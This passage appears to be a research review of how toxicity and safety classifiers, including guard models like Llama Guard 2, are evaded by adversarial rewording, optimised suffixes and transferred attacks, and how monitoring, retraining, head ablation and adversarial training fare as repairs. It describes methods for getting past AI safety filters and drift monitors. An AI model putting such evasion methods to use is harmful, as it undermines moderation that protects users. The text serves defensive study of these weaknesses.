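The statistic cannot exceed the share of new prompts, and small values are hard to distinguish from noise. This fits Leong's finding that the monitor needed a share of at least 20 percent to detect 80 percent of steady shifts. In our recall example, if violations make up 2 percent of posts, the new forms rise only from 0.04 to 0.4 percent of all traffic. Recall falls by 9 points, but the monitor has almost nothing to detect. In a simulation, a method that adds up small deviations over time detected shares as low as 4 percent after about 930 prompts, but that is still ten times the 0.4 percent in this example.

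A more serious problem is that the monitor can miss new violations that the classifier doesn't recognise. If the classifier gives them the same low scores as harmless posts, $F_{\text{new}}$ and $F_{\text{ref}}$ are nearly equal, and $D$ stays close to zero however common the violations become. Leong's results on paraphrases are consistent with this. The alarm took more than twice as long on average for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as for the two small classifiers. In a separate test, a statistical procedure listed the labels compatible with each score. The list included the correct label, "unsafe", for fewer than 20 percent of paraphrases with the two guard models, compared with almost 40 percent with the small classifiers.

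Successful attacks are the extreme case of live traffic differing from the training data. When Leong streamed 22 prompts that DeBERTa had already misclassified, DeBERTa's own monitor failed to detect the change in inputs in 38 of 40 runs.

Harmless changes in traffic cause false alarms. On a mixture of chat, code and creative writing, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Setting the threshold on a sample of the same mixture reduced the rate to 2.6 percent, so a platform has to set the threshold on its own traffic and reset it as that traffic changes.

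### Whether retraining ends the vulnerability

Collecting the new inputs, labeling them and retraining works for ordinary distribution shift, because the new distribution stays the same while the classifier learns it. For example, users who write "unalive" out of habit will keep writing it after the classifier has learned the word. Retraining would also fix adversarial vulnerability if it were only distribution shift.

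*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) describes retraining a toxicity classifier on messages written to evade it. Crowd workers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers trained a new classifier on these messages and asked the workers to evade that one too. They ran three rounds of this, with new messages from the workers each time.

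In the later rounds, a message counted only if it got past both the original classifier and the latest one. This rule excluded any new weaknesses that retraining might have created, so every success exposed a weakness that the original already had and that retraining had not removed. The first round had therefore found only some of the original classifier's errors.

The adversarial training by Howe and colleagues did not reliably protect against strings placed at the beginning of a text. Retraining does help, though. *RADAR* reports that its fake news detector generally improved from round to round as the researchers trained it on new rewrites.

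A defender of the pure shift account can reply that the attacker's distribution changes with every retraining. The first attack draws from $P_{f_1}$. Retraining on those inputs produces a classifier $f_2$, which may be very good on $P_{f_1}$, but the attacker now draws from $P_{f_2}$. New attacks would then succeed because the platform is always training on the previous distribution, as it would be with slang that changed every week. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021) similarly predicts that determined adversaries will eventually evade any manipulated-video detector they can test repeatedly.

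Testing a classifier with old attacks can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker would find. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tested a detector that protects AI agents from instructions hidden in the text they process. On one benchmark, none of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, but 8.0 percent succeeded against the same detector when they were adapted to it.

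The reply is right about the sequence of events, but it removes the prediction that made the shift account testable. If any successful attack counts as a new distribution, no retraining result could count against the account. The reply also doesn't explain why $f_2$ has errors for the attacker to find. Slang changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier, whereas an attacker searches for whatever the current classifier gets wrong. Sometimes the attacker's text is ordinary. An insult with a few friendly words added could appear in any week's traffic, and the attacker only makes such posts more common. In those cases, shift explains how often the weakness shows up, but what the classifier learned causes it.

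Retraining can be useful even if new attacks still succeed, because they may take more effort. Suppose each attempt to disguise a post initially has a 30 percent chance of success, and retraining reduces it to 3 percent. A user who makes five independent attempts then has a 14 percent chance of succeeding at least once, down from 83 percent, and needs about 33 attempts on average instead of three. That is a serious obstacle on a platform that bans accounts, but not for someone who can test disguises on a downloaded guard model. The number of attempts needed in each round would therefore measure progress better than whether anyone succeeded.

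### Natural shift as a guide to attacks

Platforms can measure a classifier's robustness to natural shift by testing it on posts from a later month or another community. This costs less than commissioning attacks, but the results don't reliably predict how the classifier will perform under attack.

Leong's DeBERTa classifier, for example, held up well against rewording. Jailbreaks built from known templates fooled it 1 percent of the time. When a language model rephrased 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each, using the classifier's score as feedback, only one got through. But a white-box search for short strings to add to a prompt succeeded on 47 of 100 prompts. The attacks had different budgets, so the figures don't measure exactly how much harder one is than another, but they show that a classifier can withstand many natural-sounding changes and still fail against an optimised one. The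 detector of machine-written posts, by contrast, withstood unfamiliar attacks but failed on new human writing.

In image classifiers, too, robustness to blur and noise is partly separate from robustness to attacks. Stevinson and colleagues widened the final layer of their vision transformers, which helped much more with blurred and noisy images than with attacks. But the noise training that Ford and colleagues tried helped with both.

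The tests differ because recall on a new month's posts is an average, which rare errors barely change, while an attacker looks for those errors. Fomin therefore treats tests on unseen datasets and tests with adaptive attacks as complementary checks before a classifier is deployed, and cites work in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defenses.

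## What internal analysis and repair of toxicity classifiers show

Retraining changes the whole classifier, so researchers can't tell from an improvement which part was at fault. They can also switch off one component of a trained classifier and check whether attacks still work. If one component is responsible for most of the vulnerability, removing it might be an easy repair, and its normal function might help explain the weakness.

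A study from September 2025, revised in September 2026, applied this method to toxicity classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers trained each on two datasets, Jigsaw and ToxiGen. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, while ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minorities, many of them hateful without any slurs. The study also covers Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters.

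### Silencing one attention head

All three models are transformers. They split a text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and keep a list of activations for each token that every layer updates. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. In "They are vermin", a head might carry information from "vermin" to "they", so that later layers can represent an insult aimed at a group. Leaving out some details, head $k$ adds this to the activations of token $i$:

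$$o_i^{(k)} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(k)}\, V^{(k)} h_j, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_k m_k\, o_i^{(k)}.$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 and determine how much token $i$ takes from each token $j$. The matrix $V$ determines which information the head copies. Normally every $m_k$ is 1, and setting $m_k$ to 0 silences head $k$. BERT has 144 heads in 12 layers, and Llama Guard 2 has 1,024 in 32.

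The researchers used a white-box attack that calculates which changes to the embeddings would push the classifier towards the wrong label, and chooses replacement words accordingly within a perturbation budget. They then silenced one head at a time and reran the classifier on the successful attacks. They call a head vulnerable if silencing it restores correct labels on attacked text, and crucial if silencing it causes errors on unaltered text.

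On Jigsaw, silencing the best single head raised accuracy on attacked text by 50.5 points for BERT and 70.4 for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, the gain was about 24 points for each model. The test contained only successful attacks, so accuracy started near zero and the gain is roughly the share of attacks that stopped working. To check that the gains were not due to a chance choice of head, the researchers chose heads on half of the attacked texts and tested them on the other half. The table gives accuracy in percent on the second half.

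| Classifier and dataset | 1 head silenced | 2 heads | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 50.9 | 65.7 | 76.6 | 84.7 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 71.6 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 23.1 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 24.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 39.7 |

The study concludes that the Jigsaw classifiers have a concentrated bottleneck, while the ToxiGen classifiers spread the same work over many heads. Silencing one head reportedly lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by at most 0.6 points, which would be an unusually small loss for a defense.

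### Which errors the repair corrects

Of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts in the test, only 583 were toxic, but 5,026 attacks on BERT succeeded. At least 4,443 of those attacks, or 88 percent, must therefore have made harmless text look toxic, which makes them adversarial examples but not evasions. For RoBERTa, 2,415 attacks succeeded, so at least 76 percent were of the same kind.

Silencing a head that supplies evidence of toxicity lowers the toxicity score of every text whose score depended on that head. Harmless texts that an attack had pushed above the threshold drop back below it. However, toxic texts that an attack had pushed below the threshold stay there, and some unaltered toxic texts fall below it too. Raising the threshold would have a similar effect.

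An experiment in the study's appendix can be used to check this. The researchers silenced the two most vulnerable heads and varied the share of toxic texts in the test set from 10 to 90 percent. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, as the toxic share rose, the gain on attacked text shrank from 87.06 to 9.90 points and the loss of clean accuracy grew from 1.67 to 36.88 points.

If $q$ is the share of toxic texts, the overall change in accuracy is a weighted average of the changes for toxic and harmless texts:

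$$\Delta(q) = q\,\Delta_{\text{toxic}} + (1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Extending the lines through the results at 10 and 90 percent gives a separate estimate for each kind of text. The results in between lie within about half a point of these lines. The table gives the estimated changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Classifier and dataset | Unaltered toxic | Unaltered harmless | Attacked toxic | Attacked harmless |
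|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | −21 | +1 | 0 | +74 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | −41 | +3 | 0 | +97 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | −2 | +1 | +13 | +34 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +1 | −3 | +40 | +26 |

On Jigsaw, the repair did not reduce evasion. Almost all of the gain came from harmless texts, and RoBERTa lost about 41 points of recall on undisguised abuse. The estimates also agree with the earlier test on held-out attacks. If 88 percent of the attacked texts were harmless and the repair corrected 74 percent of those, BERT's accuracy with two heads silenced should be about 65 percent. The measured accuracy was 65.7 percent.

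Silencing heads lowers clean accuracy only slightly because most of the test comments are harmless. In a sample of 10,000 comments with the same toxic share as the Jigsaw test, about 790 would be toxic. With two heads silenced, RoBERTa would miss about 330 more of these and wrongly flag about 250 fewer harmless comments. Its accuracy would fall by less than a point, although it had lost much of its ability to detect abuse. On a balanced version of Jigsaw, silencing even one head lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points.

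The study interprets the experiment as confirmation that these heads selectively detect toxic text. That seems right for Jigsaw, but it also means that silencing them removes part of a moderation classifier's ability to detect toxic text.

The ToxiGen results are better evidence of a real repair. Accuracy rose on both toxic and harmless attacked texts, whereas changing the threshold would raise it on one and lower it on the other. For RoBERTa, about 40 percent of successful evasions stopped working, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. The researchers suggest that silencing these heads makes this classifier more likely to label text "toxic". That could explain part of the 40 percent, but not the improvement on harmless texts.

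Gains on ToxiGen also depended on the group mentioned. In one analysis, silencing the most sensitive head for each group raised accuracy on attacked text by 51.35 points for statements about women and 29.83 for statements about Muslims. These differences measure how well the repair works for each group, though the study treats them as evidence of unequal vulnerability. A group's gain could be small because few heads cause its errors or because many do. A platform would also need separate figures for hateful and harmless statements, since wrongly flagging harmless posts about a group and missing hateful ones are different harms.

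### Early heads in Llama Guard 2

Attacks created using BERT and RoBERTa mostly failed against Llama Guard 2, so the researchers attacked it directly. They reported success on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, or 80.45 percent. But in a separate test on 500 unaltered ToxiGen texts, the model was only 69.2 percent accurate. At that rate, it would have classified about 1,384 of the 2,000 texts correctly before the attack. Unless the researchers selected texts it already classified correctly, more than 200 of the reported successes were probably texts it would have misclassified anyway.

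Silencing one head in the second layer raised accuracy on 1,000 successfully attacked texts from 3.3 to 40.6 percent. Four of the five most vulnerable heads were in the first two layers. The heads that mattered most for unaltered text were in the eighth to fifteenth layers, and none of the top ten was among the ten most vulnerable. The researchers infer that the model uses entirely separate parts for recognising hate speech and for the features that the attack exploits.

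The lack of overlap is weak support for this. Two random lists of ten heads out of 1,024 would share no heads about 91 percent of the time. BERT has fewer heads, and random lists of ten would overlap about half the time, so its two lists could overlap more for that reason alone. The list for unaltered text is also noisy. Silencing its top head lowered accuracy by 4 points, or 20 of the 500 texts, but silencing another head on the list slightly improved accuracy, and silencing a third left it unchanged. The concentration of vulnerable heads in the first two layers is more informative, because it would rarely arise by chance.

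Silencing different vulnerable heads seems to repair many of the same attacks. Silencing the second-best head alone recovered 33.0 points, but silencing it together with the best one added less than a point. With three heads silenced, accuracy fell to 38.2 percent. These heads may be steps in one pathway, so that breaking it anywhere is enough to stop the attack. Or the attacked texts may lie so close to the decision boundary that many unrelated disturbances move them back across it. Adding random noise of the same size to the early layers would help distinguish these explanations. If noise recovered nearly as many texts as silencing the head, the head would have no special role in the attack.

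Early layers mostly process individual words and their neighbours, so an early location fits an attack on surface wording. The study proposes that larger models form abstract representations earlier, which leaves surface patterns exposed only in the first layers. This is based on three models, whose most vulnerable heads were three quarters, half and 3 percent of the way through the network. The models differ in design and training as well as size.

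Finding a vulnerable head shows where an attack passes through the network, but not why the attack is possible there. A head can copy a false toxicity signal because two features overlap, because the training data contained a fragile pattern, or because many small changes to the embeddings added up. Testing the first explanation, known as interference, would require breaking the head's activations into features and checking whether the overlaps between them predict which replacement words fool the classifier.

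### Training on attacked text

The same study compared silencing heads with adversarial training, which made small changes to the embeddings at each training step. Adversarial training was fairly stable on ToxiGen, where accuracy on attacked text reached 35.0 percent for BERT and 38.7 percent for RoBERTa, well above the result of silencing one head. On Jigsaw, the training collapsed. RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked text fell from 69.0 percent after one pass through the data to 12.4 percent after two. BERT's rose to 42.7 percent after three passes, then fell to 6.0 percent after five. Clean accuracy stayed near 94 percent throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the collapse.

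The researchers blame the bottleneck heads, arguing that the training changes act mainly through them and that the classifier comes to depend on them too much. But single-step adversarial training can also collapse in image networks, when they learn to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. The class ratio could also explain the failure. A classifier that becomes slightly more likely to flag text could fail on thousands of attacked harmless comments while its clean accuracy barely changes. Repeating the training on balanced data, with the suspect heads disabled from the start, would test both the bottleneck-head and class-ratio explanations.

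Augmentation, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training set, worked best on ToxiGen but had significant drawbacks on Jigsaw. The study attributes this difference to whether the classifier relies on one bottleneck or a distributed circuit. That explanation is a hypothesis, because there are only two datasets and they also differ in authorship, subject and share of toxic texts.

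Adversarial training had helped more consistently in experiments by Kurita and colleagues, who disguised words and added harmless ones in the training data as well as the test data. The table gives the retrained classifiers' recall on altered text and the share of lost recall that retraining restored.

| Classifier | Wikipedia, recall | Wikipedia, loss restored | Tweets, recall | Tweets, loss restored |
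|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.632 | 60% | 0.408 | 43% |
| fastText-based network | 0.643 | 38% | 0.540 | 67% |
| ELMo-based network | 0.696 | 40% | 0.579 | 93% |
| BERT-based network | 0.765 | 52% | 0.446 | 27% |

Some of this improvement came from flagging comments more readily. BERT's recall on altered Wikipedia comments rose from 0.604 to 0.765, but the F1 scores imply that its precision fell from 0.59 to 0.51. The AUC rose from 0.901 to 0.940, so the classifier also got better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. On unaltered comments, recall fell from 0.914 to 0.904 and F1 from 0.685 to 0.653.

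Disguised words caused most of the drop in recall. BERT's recall was 0.882 when the only change to comments was added harmless words, and training on such comments raised it to 0.904. With only disguised words, recall was 0.608 before training and 0.697 after. Combining BERT with the classifier built on the denoising network, and adversarially training both, gave the highest recall on altered comments, 0.799 on Wikipedia and 0.604 on tweets. The two classifiers had different weaknesses, so each could catch some of what the other missed.

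The logistic regression row is the most useful for judging explanations. The model has no hidden layers in which features could interfere, yet it lost more than half its recall under attack and regained 60 percent of the loss on Wikipedia after being trained on disguised words. Reliance on familiar spellings is enough to explain both results. The networks may have other weaknesses, but these aren't needed to explain why they fail on respelled words.

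Retraining can look almost perfect when the same tool generates both the training examples and the test. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a program that alters toxic texts in set ways. Retraining a classifier on the program's output cut its error rate on words with lookalike characters from 71.3 percent to zero. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) applies the same idea to toxic text inside images. Retraining cut the error rate on one kind of font change from 100 to 10 percent without lowering accuracy on the original test set.

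In both cases the researchers labelled every altered text they added as toxic, so the classifier could have learned to treat lookalike characters or odd fonts as signs of abuse. It would then catch all the altered insults but also flag a harmless birthday message in a decorative font. An ordinary test set wouldn't reveal this if it contained few altered harmless texts. Adding harmless texts with the same alterations to the training set would remove this shortcut, and adding them to the test set would show whether the classifier had learned to recognize the disguised words.

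Both papers retrained only academic models, because commercial services don't give outsiders access to their models' weights. Both papers predict that industrial classifiers would benefit too, because the underlying models are similar.

Adversarial training helps less when the attacks are stronger and more varied. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a BERT classifier on rumours about news events, using attacks that changed letters, words, whole sentences or a mixture of these. The most successful attack succeeded against the ordinary classifier 74.95 percent of the time and against the adversarially trained one 63.41 percent of the time. For the other three attacks, training lowered the success rate by 4 to 10 points.

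If the weakness were only a lack of altered examples, adding them should have helped more, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. Fragile patterns can explain the remaining weakness, since a classifier may have many of them and training on one set of attacks removes only some. Geometry can also explain it, because nearby errors can remain in directions the training attacks never explored. The figures don't support one explanation over the other.

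Chai and colleagues got much better results by having a language model paraphrase each post several times and averaging the classifier's scores. The success rate of the worst attack fell to 31.91 percent with one classifier and 19.68 percent with five. Paraphrasing should often remove errors that depend on exact wording, so the improvement is consistent with classifiers relying on fragile patterns. But a paraphrase may also correct disguised spellings or move the text away from a small region of errors, so the improvement doesn't identify the cause.

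Their complete system adds a learned method of weighting the scores and trains it adversarially along with the classifiers. Without the adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 3.9 points lower for kinds of attack used in training and 3.6 points lower for a kind held back until the test. Adversarial training therefore also helped against a kind of attack not used in training, though that attack also works by altering important words.

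### Training on texts that no longer break the rules

Adversarial training uses examples whose wording has changed but whose label has not, while counterfactual training uses small edits that change the correct label, such as replacing the insult in a comment with a compliment. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains that the first kind of edit keeps a model from reacting too strongly to irrelevant changes, and the second helps a model that reacts too weakly to relevant ones. Perspective reacted too weakly in 2017, when adding a negation to a comment changed its score only slightly.

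A training set might contain "My neighbours are vermin" and the edited version "My neighbours are lovely", with opposite labels. Only the last word differs, so "neighbours" gives no information about the label within this pair. With enough such pairs, a classifier is less likely to treat words that merely accompany abuse, such as the name of a minority, as evidence of abuse.

Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Disarming Strategic Text*, a Microsoft study, automated this for advertisements and toxic comments. Their method first uses consensus among several language models to identify the words that make a text a violation. It then replaces those words with acceptable ones, following the platform's policy, and checks the rewritten texts to keep only those whose label has really changed. Training on these texts raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance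 over all thresholds, by up to 6.3 points. The best proportion of edited texts differed between tasks.

The gains favour the explanation that classifiers learn misleading correlations from their data, since the edits remove such correlations without changing the network's design. They are weaker evidence about evasion by respelling. In the example above, the pair teaches the classifier to depend on "vermin", so misspelling that word could reduce its accuracy more than before. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* found that the training generalises less well when the edits cover too few kinds of wording. Adding disguised versions of the violating words, with the original label, would address that gap.

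Researchers also can't convert six points on a precision-recall curve into a number of prevented evasions. To measure that, they would have to hold the threshold fixed and let an attacker search for texts that the new classifier misses.

### Rerunning the attack after a repair

The gains from silencing heads were all measured on attacks made against the intact classifier. The study does not describe a new search for attacks against a classifier with the heads already silenced. It chose heads using one half of the attacked texts and tested on the other, but both halves were made to fool the intact classifier, so the split doesn't show whether the repaired classifier would resist attacks made against it.

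An attacker with the weights can calculate gradients through the repaired classifier as easily as through the original, and use them to search for new attacks. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 1,000 toxic posts, and a repair makes the attack fail on 400 of them. Replaying the original attack gives an accuracy of 40 percent. If a new search finds a different change that works on 350 of those 400 posts, the classifier still catches only 50, and its robust accuracy on the 1,000 posts is 5 percent. The detector of hidden instructions described earlier also did worse against adapted attacks, though the drop was much smaller.

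In a rerun, the attacker has to know every part of the defense, which for the system of Chai and colleagues includes the paraphrasing and averaging as well as the classifiers. They assume an attacker who knows the detector, so the success rate should be measured on new altered posts generated against each finished system. Posts altered to fool plain BERT would make any other system look safer. Paraphrasing complicates the test because the language model may produce different versions of a post each time, and an attack has to succeed on average over them.

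A stronger search should also include the old attacks, because a new search can fail on a post where an earlier attack still succeeds. This is especially likely if the repair makes the gradients less informative, as setting negative outputs to zero did in the toy models. Counting a post as evaded if any attack succeeds avoids giving a repair credit for only making one search method fail. Human readers then need to confirm that the altered posts that evade the classifier still break the rules.

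For moderation, the rerun should start from violating posts that the repaired classifier catches and also report its recall on unaltered violations. Otherwise, a classifier that now misses most abuse could appear robust on the little it still catches. Researchers should also adjust the thresholds so that the original and repaired classifiers wrongly flag the same share of harmless posts. The Jigsaw comparison did not do this, so it does not show how much of the apparent repair a higher threshold could achieve without removing any heads.

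## Why an attack made on one model can work on another

Rerunning an attack on a repaired classifier requires access to its weights, which a platform's users don't have. They can instead develop an attack on a model they have downloaded and submit the altered post to the platform. If the platform's classifier misses it too, the attack has transferred. Researchers disagree about why attacks transfer, and their figures for how often this happens are hard to compare because the researchers count transfers differently.

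### What a transfer rate counts

Suppose researchers alter 1,000 posts to fool one model and then test a second model on them. The first model mislabels 600 of the altered posts, of which 80 are violations and 520 are harmless. The second model had correctly labelled the original versions of 40 of those violations and 510 of those harmless posts. It now mislabels 12 of the 40 and 6 of the 510, and its labels on all the other posts stay the same.

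| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| New errors among all attacked posts | 18 of 1,000 | 1.8% |
| New errors among attacks that fooled the first model | 18 of 600 | 3.0% |
| The same, if the second model was right at first | 18 of 550 | 3.3% |
| Old and new errors among attacks that fooled the first model | 68 of 600 | 11.3% |
| New misses among violations the second model first caught | 12 of 40 | 30% |

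The 11.3 percent includes 50 errors that the second model would have made without any attack. Only the 30 percent rate measures evasion alone, because the other rates also count harmless posts, which are far more numerous and here rarely changed label. A user who cares only whether a post stays up would succeed more often than that, because 52 of the 80 violations now get through, including 40 that the second model would have missed without any attack.

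### From BERT and RoBERTa to Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), who silenced attention heads in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, also measured how often attacks transferred between moderation models. They gave Llama Guard 2 the altered texts that had fooled their BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They counted an attack as transferred if Llama Guard 2 labelled the original text correctly but mislabelled the altered one. All figures in the table are percentages.

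| Attack made on | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, all texts | 3.1 | 1.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Transfer, toxic texts | 26.3 | 18.9 | 42.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2's accuracy on originals | 90.5 | 90.5 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| Its accuracy on altered texts | 88.3 | 90.0 | 60.6 | 63.6 |

The transfer rates on Jigsaw are low partly because Jigsaw and Llama Guard 2 use different definitions. Jigsaw's annotators marked rude and disrespectful comments as toxic, but Llama Guard 2 checks for eleven categories of unsafe content that don't include plain rudeness. It flagged only about 6.5 percent of Jigsaw's toxic comments in their original form. Attacks on nearly all the toxic comments therefore couldn't count as transfers, because Llama Guard 2 already passed those comments unedited. Attacks on most of the harmless comments were also unlikely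 to count, because an edit that makes a comment look rude to BERT doesn't make it look unsafe under Llama Guard 2's policy.

The 26.3 percent rate for toxic text is presumably a share of the toxic comments that Llama Guard 2 caught before the attack, because it is four times the share of all toxic comments that the model caught. The Jigsaw test had 583 toxic comments, and Llama Guard 2 caught about 38 of them. The rate therefore corresponds to about 10 successful evasions, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Roughly 150 attacks on BERT transferred, and if only about 10 of them were evasions, more than nine in ten made a harmless comment look unsafe.

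ToxiGen suits Llama Guard 2 better, because hate is one of the model's eleven categories. Of the hateful statements that Llama Guard 2 would have caught unedited, 31 to 42 percent got past it after edits chosen without access to it. The overall rates of 8 to 15 percent understate evasion because they include harmless statements, which changed label less often.

Some of these transfers may have little to do with the attack. When Llama Guard 2 received the texts made to fool BERT on ToxiGen, its accuracy fell by only 7.9 points, although 14.6 percent of attacks transferred. The difference comes from texts that it mislabelled at first but labelled correctly after the changes, which make up between 2 and 7 percent of the total, depending on what the 14.6 percent is a share of. Llama Guard 2 labelled only 68.5 percent of the originals correctly, so many of them are probably near its threshold,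 where almost any rewording can change the label. The altered examples that Furniturewala and Zubiaga print are also entirely in lower case, which could affect a model that distinguishes capitals. They could have measured how much the attack itself contributed by also giving Llama Guard 2 the original texts in lower case, with an equal number of words replaced at random by near-synonyms.

Attacks made directly on Llama Guard 2 succeeded on about 80 percent of ToxiGen texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude from the contrast with transferred attacks that the model's vulnerability is real but specific to it. The contrast is less clear for evasion, because the 80 percent covers both toxic and harmless texts. A fair comparison with the 31 to 42 percent for transferred attacks would use the success rate of direct attacks on hateful statements that the model first caught.

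### Commercial services

In the Perspective tests, respellings chosen using another classifier also worked on a commercial service. The largest test of whether attacks transfer to such services used images. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, used models they had trained themselves to alter 200 photographs in 180 ways, then sent the results to four cloud vision services. The task was to name the object in each picture, so the findings apply to moderation only by analogy.

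| Service | Correct label missing (%) | First model's wrong label returned (%) | Correct label missing, near-random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 36.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 9.7 | 25.4 |

These rates are shares of all the images sent, so an image that a service would have mislabelled anyway counts as a success for the attack. Each service also has its own labels and returns several at once, so the team had to judge by hand which ones matched, such as whether "sport" was acceptable for a baseball. The team counted only labels above a minimum confidence, which was 50 percent for Google and AWS and 10 percent for the other two. Mao and colleagues discourage ranking the services by these results.

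The last column, for random noise, is the most useful for judging explanations. The noise changed every pixel value by the same amount, up or down at random, and the researchers used the first model only to check whether a pattern fooled it. On every service, this noise was more effective than the average attack. It also changed the image more than most attacks did, as measured by the Euclidean norm, and across all the attacks the size of the change had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the error rate. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from services that fail under any large disturbance, whether or not they share a weakness with the first model.

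The choice of first model mattered little. In a regression on the results, the identity of the service accounted for 64.5 percent of the variation in error rates, and the attack method accounted for another 24.3 percent. Pretraining and the treatment of the training data together added 1.1 points, and the first model's depth added nothing. But all the first models in that analysis had the same basic design and were trained on the same images, so they may have been too alike to show a larger effect.

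Pretraining made the first model more accurate, but its effect on transfer was mixed. Attacks made on the pretrained model led the commercial services to the intended wrong label more often, by 2.0 points, but made them lose the correct label less often, by 1.8 points. Both rates should have risen if pretraining had only made the first model more like the commercial ones. Mao and colleagues suggest that the same direction can lead towards a wrong class in two models even when their boundaries lie in different places. Explaining transfer by the similarity of two models therefore requires saying what is similar about them.

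### What each explanation predicts

According to the account based on fragile patterns, two networks trained on similar labelled data learn the same useful but fragile patterns, so an attack that reverses a pattern fools both. Nakkiran's experiment supports this account, because a new network could learn almost nothing from attacks chosen because they did not fool similar networks.

Another explanation is that networks that do the same task well must agree on most ordinary inputs. Their decision boundaries may therefore be close together, even if the networks rely on different patterns. If so, an attack that pushes an input well past one network's boundary also pushes it past the other's.

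Many classifiers are also fine-tuned from the same few public networks, and fine-tuning changes the original weights only slightly. A shared tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, could also help an attack transfer, because it would split a respelled word into the same tokens for both models.

According to the interference account, an attack made on one network can work on another if the same features overlap in the same way in both, because small input changes whose effects add up in the first network will also add up in the second.

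| Explanation | Transfer should be high when | Transfer should fall when |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile patterns | The labelled data are similar | The data differ, even if the starting weights are the same |
| Nearby boundaries | The attack goes well past the first boundary | The attack barely crosses it |
| Common origin | Both models started from the same network | The models were pretrained separately, even if the labelled data are the same |
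| Interference | Features overlap in the same way | The overlaps change, even if the data are the same |

A common origin is unlikely to explain the transfer from BERT to Llama Guard 2, because the two models were pretrained separately. Any of the other three explanations could account for it.

### Rotated networks and correlated data

Stevinson and colleagues give the interference account a mathematical form in their Proposition 2. In their toy network, $W_e$ contains the directions of the inputs, $w_c$ is the readout direction for class $c$, and the best attack from class $s$ to class $t$ points along $g = W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$. Take a second network whose directions are all rotated or reflected by the same matrix $Q$:

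$$W_e' = QW_e, \qquad w_c' = Qw_c, \qquad Q^\top Q = I.$$

Its best attack points along

$$g' = (QW_e)^\top Q(w_t - w_s) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_t - w_s) = g.$$

Rotating a network's activation vectors changes their directions but not their lengths or the angles between them. The attack depends only on those lengths and angles, so two networks can have completely different activations and still share the same best attack.

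Networks trained from different random starting weights (seeds) usually won't be exact rotations of each other. Stevinson and colleagues expected correlations in the data to bring them closer, and tested this with three kinds of training data: one with independent inputs, one where classes came in pairs whose inputs were active together, and one where the classes formed a circle and neighbours were often active together. For each kind, they compared 45 pairs of networks trained from different seeds.

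| Correlations in the data | Similarity of overlaps | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Around a circle | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 98 ± 11 |
| In pairs | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 33 ± 18 |
| None | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 5 ± 5 |

Similarity here is the correlation between two networks' lists of overlaps, with one overlap for each pair of classes. The values are for networks with six classes in two dimensions, and they followed the same order in larger networks.

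The spreads are wide. A rate can't exceed 100 percent, so an average of 98 with a standard deviation of 11 implies that most pairs were at or near 100 and a few were far below. For example, 44 pairs at 100 percent and one at 25 would give these figures. The 45 pairs come from only ten networks, so one unusual network affects nine of them. An independent team repeated the experiment and found the same order, but its results for the two correlated kinds of data differed in size.

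Changing the correlations also changes the inputs under attack. If neighbouring classes are often active together, their totals may be closer, and an attack with a fixed budget could then fool any network more easily. The researchers could rule this out by comparing pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data. Transfer varied a lot among networks trained on paired classes, and if overlap is responsible, the pairs of networks with the most similar overlaps should have the highest transfer rates.

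### Different overlaps, same attacks

Proposition 2 is weaker support for the interference account than it seems, because the two networks it describes are the same function. Since $Q^\top Q = I$,

$$w_c' \cdot W_e'x = w_c \cdot W_e x$$

for every input $x$ and every class $c$. The networks always give the same scores, so every attack on one works on the other, whatever makes it succeed.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version, in which the second network's activations can be transformed in any reversible way as long as its readout undoes the change. Such a transformation can change the overlaps between feature directions. For example, two features with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.28. If the second network stretches the second dimension tenfold and its readout shrinks it again,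 the similarity becomes −0.97, but no score changes and every attack on the inputs transfers perfectly. Attacks can therefore transfer even when the two networks' overlaps don't match.

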